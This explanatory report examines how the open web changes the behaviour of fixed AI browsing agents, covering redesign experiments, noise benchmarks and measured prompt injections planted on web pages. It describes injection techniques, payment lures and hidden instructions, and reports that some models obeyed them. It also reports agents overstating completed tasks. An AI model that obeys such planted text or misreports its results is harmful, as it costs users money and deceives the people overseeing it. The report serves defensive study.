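# The live web as an operating environment that no one controls for AI browsing agents

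## How a web page can change the behaviour of an unchanged agent

A language model is a program that has learned from very large amounts of text to predict what comes next. A browsing agent is a language model that uses a browser or search tool to read web pages and act on them for a user. If a user asks for a cheap train to York on Friday, the agent opens the booking sites, compares fares and, if it has permission, buys the ticket. In July 2025 Perplexity announced Comet, a browser with a built-in agent, and OpenAI launched ChatGPT Atlas that October.

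The web is the agent's operating environment, meaning everything outside the agent that it reads or acts on while it works. Nobody controls the web as a whole; shops redesign their checkouts, newspapers publish articles, strangers leave comments, and the agent may read the result the same day. An agent can therefore start to behave differently even when its model is fixed, meaning that the weights (the numbers that training produced), the instructions and the tools are the same as when the developer last tested it.

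### From request to action

The model starts with the user's request and the system prompt, a set of standing instructions from the developer. It uses these to choose a first action, usually a search query or an address to open. The browser loads the page, and software converts it into a page representation, which can be plain text, HTML code, a list of buttons and fields, or a picture of the screen. The software adds this to the context, the single running text the model works from, which also holds the request and the system prompt. The model then picks its next action, such as clicking a link or typing into a box. The software carries it out, the browser shows a new page, and the cycle repeats.

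*Constructing Challenging Browser-Use Tasks by Controlled Environment Interventions* (2026) documents the exact input of one such agent. At each step the model receives the user's instruction, its own last action with any error message, the address of the current page, and a list of the visible, clickable elements, each with a short label such as "a51". If the conversation exceeds 26,000 tokens (word fragments), the software replaces the oldest turns with a short summary of facts. It always keeps the system prompt and the latest page, so the model always receives text from the page's author alongside the developer's instructions.

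*AI Agent Systems* (Xu, 2026) describes an agent's action at step t as a draw from a probability distribution π_θ(a | o, m), where θ is the model's weights, o is what the agent has just observed and m is what it retrieves from memory. Fixing the model fixes θ, but the page still enters through o. In a longer session it also enters through m, because the agent stores some of what it has read. Any description of how the agent behaves therefore has to specify which pages it was reading.

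In Xu's loop, the environment changes state when the agent acts on it. The notation needs to be extended for the web, which also changes while the agent does nothing. A change can affect later steps too, because the page at step two depends on the link the model chose at step one. A different top search result can therefore send the agent through a different series of pages.

### What reaches the model

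Two agents with the same model can receive quite different content from the same page. *Whose Agent Are You?* (Kang, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) sorts agents by how they read a page. An agent that works from screenshots gets roughly what a person would see, and has to scroll to find a button further down. An agent that works from the HTML may get that button at once, along with text that the site hides from human visitors. Other agents use the accessibility tree, a simplified outline of roles and labels that browsers maintain for screen readers.

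A site owner who replaces a text box with a calendar, or forgets a label, may make an agent's task much harder while barely inconveniencing human visitors. *Building Browser Agents* (Vardanyan, 2025), which draws on a year of running a browser agent commercially, describes a form with a box labelled "Total Weight (kg)". The field takes more than 100 lines of HTML but only two entries in the accessibility tree, a heading numbered 38 and a text box numbered 39, and the agent fills it in with a command to type into element 39. However, many sites leave buttons without labels, so the tree can lack information the agent needs. Relying on screenshots causes other problems. Vardanyan watched Atlas spend minutes trying to click the right day in a calendar with 24-pixel cells.

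Attackers can also exploit the shared context through prompt injection, which is text in a page that an agent may treat as an instruction although the user did not give it. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a recruiter whose software uses a model to score CVs. One candidate's CV contains a hidden line telling the model to approve it. In a database, programmers can prevent this sort of attack by marking some input as data that the engine will never run as a command. A language model has no such partition and continues the text it is given, regardless of who wrote each part. David C thinks it quite possible that nobody will ever completely fix this vulnerability.

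How often a model follows instructions planted in a web page depends partly on the format in which it receives the page. In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026) took 100 different instructions from the 15,387 they had found planted online, and had 13 models summarise the surrounding pages, each supplied in four formats. They checked all 5,200 runs by hand. The models followed the planted instructions in 3.9% of runs on plain text, 1.1% on HTML, 1.1% on browser snapshots and 0.2% on the raw server response. Plain text lacks the markup and styling that would show that someone had hidden the instruction.

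The figures for HTML and raw responses make the models look better than they are, since 20% of the HTML runs and 26% of the raw-response runs ended in errors, mostly because the page was too long. The snapshot figure is better evidence because only 3.5% of those runs failed, and compliance still fell by about two thirds. Summarising a page is very different from acting on it, so none of these percentages is a harm rate for a working agent.

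Pages can change the behaviour of a fixed model in at least four ways. A new layout can move, rename or hide the control that the agent needs. Planted instructions can conflict with the user's. Pages about the model itself, such as press coverage of its past mistakes, can affect how it describes itself and answers questions. News can contradict what the model learned in training, because every model has a knowledge cutoff, a date after which its training data contains little or nothing.

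### The harm rate

Software engineers have a standard way to reckon with a changing mix of inputs. They call the mix that a system meets in use its operational profile, and they compute the overall failure rate as an average over kinds of input, with each kind weighted by its share. Tunctürk, Papadopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *More Agents, More Reliable?*, apply this sum to systems of language-model agents. With harm in place of failure and pages in place of inputs, it becomes:

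**H(t) = Σₖ sₖ(t) × hₖ**

The harm rate per page visit at time t is H(t) = Σₖ sₖ(t)hₖ, where sₖ(t) is the share of visits at that time that go to pages of kind k, and hₖ is the chance of harm on one visit to such a page. If the model and its page representation are fixed, so is each hₖ. The model has little control over the shares, which depend on what users ask for, what other people publish, how search engines rank it and which links the agent follows.

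Suppose that ordinary pages make up 99.9% of visits and lead to harm once in 100,000 visits, while hostile pages make up 0.1% and lead to harm once in 100. The table shows the overall rate of harm in this case and when one number at a time is changed. All the figures are invented.

| Invented case | Hostile share of visits | Harm per hostile visit | Harms from ordinary pages, per 100,000 visits | Harms from hostile pages, per 100,000 visits | Total |
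|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting mix | 0.1% | 1 in 100 | about 1 | 1 | about 2 |
| More hostile pages | 1% | 1 in 100 | about 1 | 10 | about 11 |
| Better attacks | 0.1% | 1 in 10 | about 1 | 10 | about 11 |

In the starting mix, the one page in a thousand that is hostile causes as much harm as all the others together. When the hostile share rises to 1%, total harm increases more than fivefold, although the model is unchanged. The last row has the same total with the original number of hostile pages, because their writers have found wording that works ten times as often. Strictly, these pages count as a new kind under the formula, because Tunctürk and colleagues ask assessors to choose kinds whose inputs are about equally difficult, and a much more effective attack does not belong with the old ones.

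*A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (2025) reports the same effect in real models, with test questions instead of web pages. The questions came from two sets, BoolQ and RACE-H, and the share from RACE-H varied from 10% to 90%. The estimated reliability of OpenAI's GPT-4o shifted noticeably because its accuracy on the two sets differs widely. Anthropic's Sonnet 4.5 performed more evenly across the sets, and its estimate stayed fairly stable.

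Evenness helps because if hₖ were the same for every kind of page, the shares would drop out of the sum. Even when the rates differ, H(t) can never exceed the largest hₖ. This is about the only bound on harm that can be calculated without knowing the mix of pages, but it is loose in the invented example, at 1 in 100, or 1,000 harms per 100,000 visits. It also relies on the assessor having thought of every kind of page.

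How often a software fault causes failures depends on how the software is used. *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* (Zhao, 2026) cites an old study of nine large IBM products, in which about a third of the observed faults belonged to a class that caused a failure, on average, once in some 5,000 years of use. Removing a hundred such faults would prevent 0.02 failures a year, while removing a single fault that causes a failure every five years would prevent 0.2. The 5,000-year figure reflects customers' habits as much as the code. A rare fault will cause failures more often if the input that triggers it becomes common, and anyone can publish that input on the web.

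Zhao separates reliability (the service works as required) from safety (freedom from intolerable harm) and security (protection against threats). A harm rate for a browsing agent combines all three, so the arithmetic of reliability engineering still applies, but deciding what counts as harm requires a separate analysis.

A developer can measure the shares only for the past. According to Tunctürk and colleagues, if m out of M logged inputs were of one kind, its expected share lies between m/(M+s) and (m+s)/(M+s), where s is a small allowance for prior ignorance. With 10 hostile pages in 10,000 visits and s = 2, again invented numbers, the range runs from 0.10% to 0.12%. This narrow range describes the mix that produced the log, and the share of hostile pages could still jump to 1% next month.

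*Collective Risk Minimization via a Bayesian Model for Statistical Software Testing* (2020) recommends that operators keep updating the counts after release and, for automated vehicles, pool them across the fleet so that the profile matches actual use sooner. A browser company could pool its agents' logs in the same way if it could tell which pages were hostile. Testing on extra hostile pages instead improves the estimates of hₖ for rare kinds, but anyone who wants the overall rate must then reweight the results by the shares in actual use, which change.

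### Where a safety argument draws its line

Engineers in hazardous industries use a safety case, a structured argument backed by evidence, to explain why they think a system is acceptably safe. The definition in the UK Ministry of Defence's *Safety Case* glossary entry limits the claim of safety to "a given application in a given operating environment". For a browsing agent, the operating environment is the hard part of that restriction.

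The assurance boundary separates what a safety case makes claims about from what it leaves out or assumes. In *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) want every case to state what lies inside this boundary, what belongs to the environment and what is out of scope. Their worked example concerns a fictional robot maker that lets an AI agent write product code. The boundary includes the model as the company has configured it, its permissions and the monitoring. The internet is listed among the things that the case relies on but does not assure. The claim lasts three months, and a new model version must go through revalidation (a fresh check that the argument still holds) before the agent regains permission to merge code. Treating the internet this way is reasonable for a coding agent, but a browsing agent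 takes most of its input from the web, so a case that assumed the web was harmless would leave out most of the risk. The developer also cannot review changes to the web before they happen, whereas chemical plants must review their own changes in advance under a duty called management of change.

In automated driving, an operational design domain is the stated set of conditions in which a system is designed to work and outside which it must not operate. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) quotes the definition for driving systems, which covers conditions such as geography, time of day and type of road. Approval of a car for motorways in clear weather is not evidence that it can drive safely on city streets in snow. In *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, Khlaaf (2023) proposed applying the idea to AI in general. Khlaaf argued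 that nobody can evaluate the risk of a general-purpose model without a stated domain, because the model has too many possible uses.

For some AI systems, safety results from testing carry over easily to deployment. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) gives the example claim that a system is safe when authorised employees use it with text-only inputs from internal data sources. The company owns those sources and can inspect them, whereas almost the opposite is true of the open web.

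A developer could declare hostile pages to be outside the domain. The claim that the agent is safe as long as nobody attacks it might well be true, but it would help very few users. The agent would also have to tell when it had left the domain. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026), which applies the concept to AI agents in banking and insurance, says an agent should recognise an input from outside its assessed domain and then halt, refuse or escalate. This is harder for a browsing agent than for a car, which can check for darkness or rain, because a hostile page does its damage largely by passing for an ordinary one. Recognising the attack is not always enough either. In six of their runs, Khodayari and colleagues saw a model point out the planted instruction and still follow it.

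Safety engineers do not require complete knowledge of a system's surroundings. *Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE)* (Hawkins, Alexander and colleagues, 2026) accepts that nobody can list every situation that may arise on an urban street. It asks instead for separate evidence that the system is safe within its defined operating context and that it remains sufficiently safe outside it. The web is harder to cover than a street because it changes by the hour and some people write pages to mislead the agent, while few people on a street are trying to control the car. Whether a defined operating context can cover the web depends on what a developer can show about the agent without knowing the pages in advance.

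## When websites are redesigned: the TimeWarp experiment

Most changes to the web have nothing to do with AI agents. A shop moves its search box, a newspaper hides its menu behind an icon, or an advert covers the button an agent was about to click. In *SKILL.nb*, El Hattami, Chapados and Pal (2026) point out that a company can often stay on an old version of a desktop program, whereas a website can change under an agent without warning.

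Whether an agent can cope with a redesign is hard to measure on the live web. A major redesign may take years to arrive, and by then the products and articles have changed too, so a lower score might only mean that the questions have become harder. Many sites also block automated visitors. The Wayback Machine keeps old copies of web pages, but an agent gets an error if it follows a link or runs a search that nobody archived.

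### Six eras of the same three sites

For *TIMEWARP*, Ishmam and Marino (2026) built three websites and gave each one six interfaces. Wiki holds articles from Simple English Wikipedia, News holds articles from Wikinews, and Shop lists about 1.18 million products copied from Amazon. Five of the interfaces imitate designs from around 2000 to 2025, and the sixth is minimal. Each of the 231 goals, such as finding out whether a certain microphone works with a Wii console, can be run on all six versions, which makes 1,386 tasks. The stored data and the goals are the same in every version, so any difference in success between versions comes from the interface or from chance.

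TimeWarp's versions of a site differ in how they work as well as how they look. On the oldest Wiki, the search box is at the bottom of the page and finds only exact titles, while later versions suggest titles as the user types. On the 2024 version of News, an agent has to click an icon before a text box appears. The older shops put product details on separate pages, and the two most recent put them in tabs.

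### What a redesign does to a small model

The largest effect appeared in Qwen-3 VL 8B, a small open-weight model that reads images as well as text. When it worked from marked screenshots, which have a label on each page element, it completed 2.6% of tasks on the oldest version and 21.4% on the fourth, a gap of 18.8 points. The gap between its best and worst versions was smaller when it read the HTML (7.4 points) or the accessibility tree (8.1 points).

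Even those smaller gaps may exaggerate the effect. Each score comes from three runs of each of 103 test goals, and with a sample that size, chance alone could produce a gap of about six points between the highest and lowest scores on six equally difficult versions. The 18.8-point gap is much too large to be due to chance alone. Ishmam and Marino conclude that agents relying on pictures are more vulnerable to redesigns, but the results for their third image-reading model, Gemma-3 12B, hardly support this, since its gap was 7.4 points with marked screenshots and 7.2 with HTML.

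Training on a single design made matters worse. The table gives the success rates of Qwen-3 4B, a text-only model, before and after training on different versions.

| Training | v1 (oldest) | v2 | v3 | v4 | v5 (modern) | v6 (minimal) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22.0% | 18.4% | 19.4% | 20.7% | 18.8% | 23.0% |
| v1 only | 23.0% | 19.1% | 16.5% | 15.2% | 9.7% | 12.9% |
| v5 only | 13.6% | 18.8% | 15.5% | 16.8% | 20.1% | 17.8% |
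| v1 to v5 | 31.7% | 30.4% | 31.7% | 31.3% | 31.0% | 29.7% |

Training on the oldest version raised the model's success rate by one point on that version but lowered it by nine on the modern one. Its success rate fell steadily as the designs became more recent. A developer who tested this model only on the old site would have seen a slight improvement and missed the larger drop.

People scored 97.1% on every version, which suggests that the redesigns did not make the goals any harder. However, participants tried each task on one randomly chosen version, then repeated only their failures and some of the harder tasks on all six. The identical scores therefore depend on the plausible but untested assumption that anyone who solved an easy task once would have solved it on every version.

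Ishmam and Marino also report a "flip rate", the share of goals that an agent solves on at least one version but not all. The untrained Qwen-3 4B had a flip rate of 75%. This is weak evidence about redesigns, because an agent with the model's average 20.4% chance of success on every attempt would have almost the same flip rate on six identical sites.

### Training on several designs

The experiment's remedy is to train small models on many versions of a site at once. A person corrects a written plan for each goal, using one version of the site, and OpenAI's GPT-5 then carries out the plan on all six. The small models learn to imitate the successful runs, including the reasoning and notes that GPT-5 wrote. After this training, average success rose from 20.4% to 37.7% for Qwen-3 4B and from 0.7% to 27.0% for Llama-3.1 8B.

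The bottom row of the table is more relevant to a safety argument because v6 was new to the model. After training on the other five versions, the model scored 29.7% on v6, against 23.0% with no training and 12.9% after training on v1 alone. The five-version training set also contained about five times as many example runs, so the variety of designs may not explain the whole gain. A variant of Qwen-3 4B that reasons at length before acting did slightly worse on v6 after training on the other five versions, scoring 27.9% against 29.5% without training.

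Ishmam and Marino prove a bound that helps to explain why variety should help. Suppose the training data has k versions with M examples from each. With high probability, the model's expected loss (its average error in imitating GPT-5) on a newly drawn version exceeds its training loss by at most:

**B√(L / 2kM) + B√(L / 2k)**

B is the largest possible loss on one example, and L grows with the number of candidate models and the required confidence. Collecting a hundred times as many examples from one site shrinks the first term to a tenth of its size but doesn't change the second. Using five versions instead of one cuts the second term by more than half.

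The bound can guide a developer but gives no usable number, because B and L are enormous for a real model. It also treats versions as independent draws from one fixed source, whereas a real site's next redesign depends on the previous one and on current fashion. A companion result bounds the loss on a particular future version by the loss on any training version plus a measure of how much the two versions differ. Estimating that difference requires data from the new version, so the developer cannot calculate this bound before the redesign arrives.

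A developer could instead retrain after every redesign. When Ishmam and Marino trained models on v6 and then on v1, performance on v6 dropped, possibly because the new training had overwritten the old. Retraining also changes the model, so the developer has to repeat the earlier tests.

Sometimes an agent's memory is outdated, rather than its weights. El Hattami and colleagues tested this on GitLab, a real website for storing and reviewing code, by moving agents from version 15.7 to versions 16.11 and 18.9. One method, SKILL.nb, stores each step of a task as a plain-language description, often with code as well. It checks the state of the page before relying on the code, and if the check fails, the agent works from the description. Rival methods that kept their notes from the old version scored 10.6 to 14.4 points lower than when they started afresh on the new one. SKILL.nb lost 1.7 points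 on 16.11 and gained 0.6 on 18.9.

*SCAFFOLD* (2026) also stores reusable skills, and finds a search box by its role on the page instead of by an internal name that the site's programmers may change. Its success rate fell by at most 2.1 points when the researchers added delays, shuffled those names or repeated the tasks a week later, compared with 3.6 to 4.4 points for two other methods. Repeating the tasks a week later was a mild test, because the sites were self-hosted copies that hardly change on their own.

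### Larger models and messier pages

TimeWarp provides little evidence about the strongest models. GPT-5 completed 98.6% of the training tasks, but it was given the corrected plans and the expected answers. Without the human corrections, it completed 60–70% of a small subset. The main results come from models with 4 to 12 billion parameters on three kinds of site.

*StressWeb* (Bai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested eight larger or commercial models on ten purpose-built websites, including a shop, a calendar and an email service. It ran 149 tasks under normal conditions and under six kinds of disturbance. The scores below are the share of checkpoints passed, such as reaching the right page or filling in a form correctly.

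| Condition | What changes | Average of eight models | GPT-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | Nothing | 53.9% | 55.5% | 55.0% |
| Messy code | Split text, hidden and decoy elements | 49.8% | 49.6% | 51.5% |
| Failed actions | Clicks and typing fail 35% of the time | 46.1% | 45.5% | 47.7% |
| Shifted layout | Elements move, rotate or change size | 45.8% | 49.1% | 41.6% |
| Pop-ups | Windows interrupt the task | 43.0% | 39.8% | 42.3% |
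| Double-click, announced | Some buttons need two clicks, and the page says so | 31.3% | 29.0% | 39.0% |
| Double-click, unannounced | The same, with no notice | 26.2% | 23.4% | 28.9% |

Graduate students passed every checkpoint in every condition, with at most about three extra steps on average. The models coped fairly well with ugly pages but badly with a button that didn't work in the usual way. Few real sites require a double-click, so the bottom two rows are better read as a test of whether an agent notices that its action did nothing. Agents often failed to notice, and with the unannounced double-click they repeated an identical action in 96% of runs. One did so 92 times in a row.

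Newer models still have trouble. In *RealGUINoise*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) added 42 kinds of everyday interference, such as pop-ups, slow loading and confusing labels, to saved copies of websites and to phone apps. They tested seven agents, six running on GPT-5.5 and one on Claude Opus 4.8, and gave each agent three attempts at each task. The share of tasks with at least one success fell by between 13.8% and 78.6% of its original value, depending on the agent. The limit of ten steps per attempt probably contributes to the drop, because an agent that uses two steps to close a pop-up has only eight left. Since most of the agents share a model, the wide range suggests that the software around the model accounts for much of the variation.

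On live sites, the agent may not reach the page at all. In *OpenWebRL*, Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained a small agent on real websites, where it met obstacles including pop-ups, redirects, bot detection, blocked access and network errors. They sorted 100 failed runs by hand and attributed 51 to access and environment problems, such as CAPTCHAs (puzzles meant to keep bots out) and pages that would not load. Another 27 came from poor reasoning or missing knowledge, 13 from misreading or misclicking the page, and 9 from unclear tasks or grading errors. The agent ran without a paid browser service that solves CAPTCHAs, so access problems would cause fewer failures for an agent that had one.

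### From a failed task to a harmful one

An agent that stops at a CAPTCHA and tells the user has failed safely. This failure lowers the success rate as much as buying the wrong item does, so success rates cannot replace harm rates in the formula for overall harm. If a redesign makes an agent give up more often, both its success rate and the harm it causes can fall.

The danger is greater when the agent does not notice the failure. In one run that Yang and colleagues reproduce, the user asks for the nearest five-star dentist to the postcode 98011. The site is showing results for Quincy, a town with a different postcode. The agent applies the five-star filter, never changes the location, and confidently recommends a dentist "0.2 miles away". The user would probably spot the mistake on reading the address. If the agent had also had permission to book and pay, the user might have discovered the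 mistake only after the agent had paid.

Bai and colleagues measured this kind of overconfidence and found that agents overstated their success even on clean pages. In the worst condition, agents reported up to 5.3 times as many completed tasks as they had actually completed. A user or monitoring system that relies on the agent's report would therefore miss many of the failures a redesign causes.

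RealGUINoise comes closest of these experiments to measuring harm. For each task, annotators listed in advance which actions and consequences would be unsafe, and automated judges scored the runs against those lists. The overall safety score fell when the pages were noisy, although nobody had designed the noise as an attack. Even when an agent completed a task both with and without noise, it often took quite different steps, so a safe run on a clean page is limited evidence of what the agent will do on a noisy one.

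On a shopping site, an ordinary redesign could lead an agent to buy the wrong item. Among the misclicks in the failed runs, Yang and colleagues found cases where the agent did not notice that a filter had not been applied. An agent that makes this mistake with a size filter could buy shoes in the wrong size. Repeated clicking could also place a duplicate order if a slow page gives no sign that the first one went through.

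A redesign could also remove a safeguard. Suppose an agent is told to ask the user for approval when it reaches the "Review your order" page, and the shop then replaces that page with a single "Buy now" button. The agent never reaches the page where it was supposed to stop, so it pays without asking. A rule requiring approval before any payment would still work after the redesign, provided the software could recognise a payment.

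Better feedback can catch some errors earlier. The browser software in OpenWebRL compares the page before and after each action and sends the model a message describing the result, for example that a click had no visible effect or that a field contains different text from what the agent typed. Agents trained without these messages scored 5.2 to 8.0 points lower on three sets of live-web tasks. Yang and colleagues still warn that errors can build up over a long task, especially one that involves making purchases or submitting forms, and they recommend human confirmation or limits on which sites an agent may use. Confirmation works best if the user sees the actual order, because a summary written by the agent would repeat the agent's mistake, as it did with the dentist in Quincy.

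## Instructions for AI agents found on the public web

Some text on the web is written specifically for AI systems to read. Examples of this kind of prompt injection include job seekers hiding praise of themselves on their home pages, bloggers forbidding chatbots to copy their posts, and scammers trying to get agents to send them money.

### Counting planted instructions

Khodayari and colleagues made the most detailed count. Their main source was Common Crawl, a public archive that saves two to three billion web pages a month. They processed about half of the October 2025 edition, or 1.2 billion addresses on 24.8 million hosts (roughly, websites). They added 3,346 pages from Censys and Shodan, two services that scan the internet for connected machines and so find servers that ordinary crawlers miss.

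They searched all of this for 3,963 phrases typical of prompt injection, mostly variations on telling a model to ignore its earlier instructions, and got 31,206 matches. About half were false alarms, since tutorials and news stories about prompt injection contain the same phrases. Two reviewers sorted the matches into groups, opened representative pages in a browser and confirmed 15,387 planted instructions on 11,722 pages. They accepted every match in an HTTP header, the metadata a server sends before the page, because such phrases have no ordinary use there. That assumption is reasonable, but it means that just over half of the 15,387 instructions were not checked manually.

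In Common Crawl, 9,676 of the 1.2 billion pages, or about one in 124,000, held a planted instruction. The pages from Censys and Shodan cannot be used to estimate how common planted instructions are, because the researchers found those pages by searching for the phrases.

The true number is almost certainly higher. The phrase list misses instructions in other languages, coded text or unfamiliar wording. The search also ignored images, although an agent that works from screenshots can read text in them. Common Crawl contains little social media and nothing behind a login. A site can also send the instruction only to visitors that appear to be AI agents and show everyone else a clean page. *Prompt injection in HTTP headers* (Andrews, 2026) found 139 sites whose headers already recorded whether the visitor was an AI bot.

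Andrews read the headers of 217 million responses, a tenth of the September 2026 Common Crawl. Headers aimed at AI systems came from 7,959 sites, and most pointed to a file or service meant for such systems. Only 30 sites sent injection attempts, 22 of them pranks. Andrews works for Signals Corps, which sells protection for AI agents and so had little commercial reason to report such a small number.

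### Who writes them and why

Site owners write most of the instructions aimed at AI agents. Khodayari and colleagues found 78.4% of the instructions in a site's own content and 20.1% in material that other people had posted on a platform, while 1.4% came from user interactions. An agent that avoided unfamiliar sites could still encounter planted text, because a stranger can put it in a listing on a familiar site.

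The researchers also sorted the instructions by purpose. Some have more than one purpose, so the counts in the table add up to more than 15,387.

| Purpose | What the writer wants from the AI system | Instructions | Hosts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disruption | Random numbers, endless repetition or, rarely, a destructive command | 8,894 | 1,864 |
| Data protection | No copying of personal details or copyrighted work, and no training on it | 4,093 | 1,795 |
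| Bot detection | A phrase or request that gives it away as an AI | 3,096 | 245 |
| Unclear | Some unrelated output, for no evident reason | 2,632 | 121 |
| Reputation | Praise, a citation, a good review or a job recommendation | 1,521 | 139 |
| Data theft | Its system prompt or secret keys | 13 | 10 |

Khodayari and colleagues class disruption as offensive, but much of it may be self-defence. The dataset has 2,042 hosts, so at least 1,617 must carry both disruptive and data-protection instructions. A site owner who wants to keep away scrapers (programs that copy sites in bulk) can forbid copying and also try to spoil what they collect. Other disruptive instructions are jokes, such as one blogger's request that any model reading a certain post print the name of a vegetable five million times. Only 157 instructions call for something like deleting files or a database.

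Bot detection can hurt a user even when the site owner means no harm. Some job adverts contain hidden text asking any AI that writes an application to include a particular phrase. If an agent applying for a user obeys, the phrase shows the employer that an AI wrote the application, and the employer may reject it.

Many of the confirmed instructions are copies. They reduce to 363 templates, and 54 of these account for 95% of the total. The most common, a demand for random numbers, appears 3,504 times. Another appears on 1,018 hosts, almost exactly once on each, which suggests a single operator or a shared server configuration more than a thousand independent authors. The concentration is partly a result of the method, because a search for known phrases finds text that resembles them. A filter built from the 54 templates would catch most of this collection, but an author could evade it by rewording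 the text.

### Where the text is hidden

At least 87% of the instructions are invisible to human readers. About 70% are in parts of a page that browsers never display, such as headers, programmers' comments and data for search engines. Another 4,608 were in ordinary page elements, and the researchers opened those pages in January 2026 to check what a visitor would see. Styling hid 2,703 of these instructions, usually through text in the background colour, text underneath another element or text outside the visible area. Only 236 were in plain view, and nearly all the rest were no longer on the page.

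Where an instruction is hidden affects which agents receive it. An agent that works from screenshots never gets a header or a comment. One that works from plain text gets many things a person would not see. Saxton (2026) demonstrated this in *Hidden prompts in web content* with a fake council page about bin collections. The page contained six instructions, five hidden in different ways and one in a visible note. Text extraction dropped the two in a comment and an image description, but kept the other four as ordinary text, like the collection days.

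This is probably why plain text had the lowest compliance rate in the summarisation test by Khodayari and colleagues. The 3.9% they measured may understate how often models followed the instructions that reached them, because the standard tool they used to extract the text may have removed some instructions along with the comments and headers.

### Which models complied

The 13 models in that test differed considerably. The table gives results across all four page formats. "Flagged" means the model pointed out the planted instruction.

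| Model class | Models | Runs | Followed the instruction | Flagged it | Failed with an error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small, up to 8 billion parameters | 3 | 1,200 | 50 (4.2%) | 4.8% | 16.2% |
| Medium, 8 to 70 billion | 5 | 2,000 | 12 (0.6%) | 20.7% | 14.2% |
| Large, 70 billion or more | 3 | 1,200 | 14 (1.2%) | 13.8% | 12.0% |
| Closed, size not public | 2 | 800 | 5 (0.6%) | 25.1% | 3.9% |

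Small models account for 50 of the 81 runs in which a model followed the instruction. On plain text, they followed it 8.0% of the time, compared with 2.4% to 3.4% for the other model classes. Medium and closed models almost never followed it in formats other than plain text.

Small models are clearly worse, but the other classes are too close to rank on so few cases. The closed class (ByteDance's Seed 2.0 mini and OpenAI's GPT-5.4) had five cases in 800 runs, so its true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.2% to 1.5%, even if all the runs are independent.

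The models had no links to follow and nothing to buy, so these were not tests of full agents. Complying usually meant producing odd text, such as a summary in German. A real agent might do better because its developer has added safeguards, or worse because it works for longer and has tools.

In a test closer to a working agent, Andrews ran three of Anthropic's Claude models in Claude Code, the company's coding tool. By default, the models noticed the test instructions in the headers but did not act on them. When the user asked them to do as the site directed, they complied in seven of nine runs. Users sometimes have good reason to ask for this, such as when they want an agent to install software by following the steps on a page.

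### Lures that ask for money

Security companies have found planted instructions with more serious aims. *Fooling AI Agents* (2026), by Palo Alto Networks' Unit 42 research team, draws on the company's detections. Its main example is a scam advert for "military glasses" whose page contained 24 attempts to persuade an AI ad reviewer to approve the advert, some of them hidden, encoded or translated into other languages. Unit 42 knows of no confirmed case in which such an attack fooled a working ad reviewer.

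The post describes twelve more cases. Several target agents that can pay, with text meant to make them buy a subscription or running shoes, donate, or send $5,000 to a PayPal account. Producing nonsense output was still the most common aim, at 28.6% of detections, followed by destroying data at 14.2% and getting past content moderation at 9.5%. Security products look for threats, so these shares probably overstate how much of the planted text on the web is malicious.

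*Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (2026), from Zscaler, another security company, describes a fake documentation page for a Python library. The page's author filled it with search terms so that it would rank highly for programmers with installation problems. Hidden text tells the agent that an error has occurred, that a $3 licence will fix it, and where to pay. Zscaler tested 26 models in an agent that had a payment tool, no spending limit and no real money. Four paid: two versions of Meta's Llama, and Google's Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

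Four out of 26 is far above the compliance rates in the summarisation test. The models and tasks differ too much for a direct comparison, but the wording probably explains some of the gap. Nearly all the instructions Khodayari and colleagues collected are open commands to abandon the task, whereas the fake licence looks like a step towards completing it.

Zscaler's second case is a site that imitates DeBank, which tracks cryptocurrency holdings. Hidden text on the fake site presents it to models as the official address. When the researchers also supplied the real site, no model accepted the fake. Without the real site, GPT-5.4 accepted the fake when given other sources alongside it, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 accepted it when given nothing else. The same model can therefore accept or reject a page depending on what else it has read.

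It is unclear whether anyone has made money from the licence lure. According to SC Media, the cryptocurrency wallet named on the page had received some payments, but none for the small sum the page requested. Amit Banker, Zscaler's director of security research, suspects that its owner chose a low price to avoid fraud alerts and stay within agents' spending limits. If so, a cap on each payment would do little to stop this kind of theft.

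The same few people may be behind many of these reports. Zscaler also lists the running-shoe site from Unit 42's list, and reports that a single GitHub account links to it and nine similar sites. Sewani's *10 Indirect Prompt Injection Payloads Caught in the Wild* presents findings from a third company, Forcepoint, including another PayPal lure. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* reports that Forcepoint saw the same templates on several domains and took this as a sign of organised tooling, but found no sophisticated, coordinated campaign.

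In *Prompt Injection Experiment*, the computer scientist Monperrus (2026) put one of three hidden instructions on pages of his own website for eleven days in April 2026. Each asked AI agents to visit a certain web address and add their own name to it. Of 48 outside requests to that address, 10 or 11 (his two tables disagree) contained the code that identified the hidden text, but none of these also contained a real name.

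Monperrus concludes that OpenAI's and Baidu's crawlers carried out part of the instruction. A simpler explanation fits most of the requests: the address already contained the code, so a crawler that collects every link it finds would send the code even if no model followed the instruction. OpenAI's crawler once sent the placeholder instead of the name, as simple copying would. The experiment ended early because someone reported the hidden text to the hosting company as a breach of its rules.

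### How long they last, and whether they are spreading

Many planted instructions are old. Khodayari and colleagues looked up earlier copies of their Common Crawl pages in the Internet Archive. Among pages with an archived copy, 93.1% already contained planted text three months earlier, 77.3% six months earlier and 65.8% a year earlier.

These figures make the practice look more stable than it is, because they cover only pages that still had planted text in October 2025 and miss any text removed before then. Of the 4,608 instructions in ordinary page elements, 1,583 (34%) were gone by January 2026. Some had been in job adverts that expired or forms that the owner changed. The missing instructions came from only 95 hosts, so changes on a few large platforms could explain much of the loss.

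The best evidence of a trend comes from Google. For *AI threats in the wild* (2026), Brunner, Liu and Pande searched several monthly editions of Common Crawl for known phrases, used the Gemini model to classify each match by intent, and then reviewed the results by hand. The number of matches in their malicious category, which covers attempts to steal data or destroy files, rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026, a rate that would triple it in a year.

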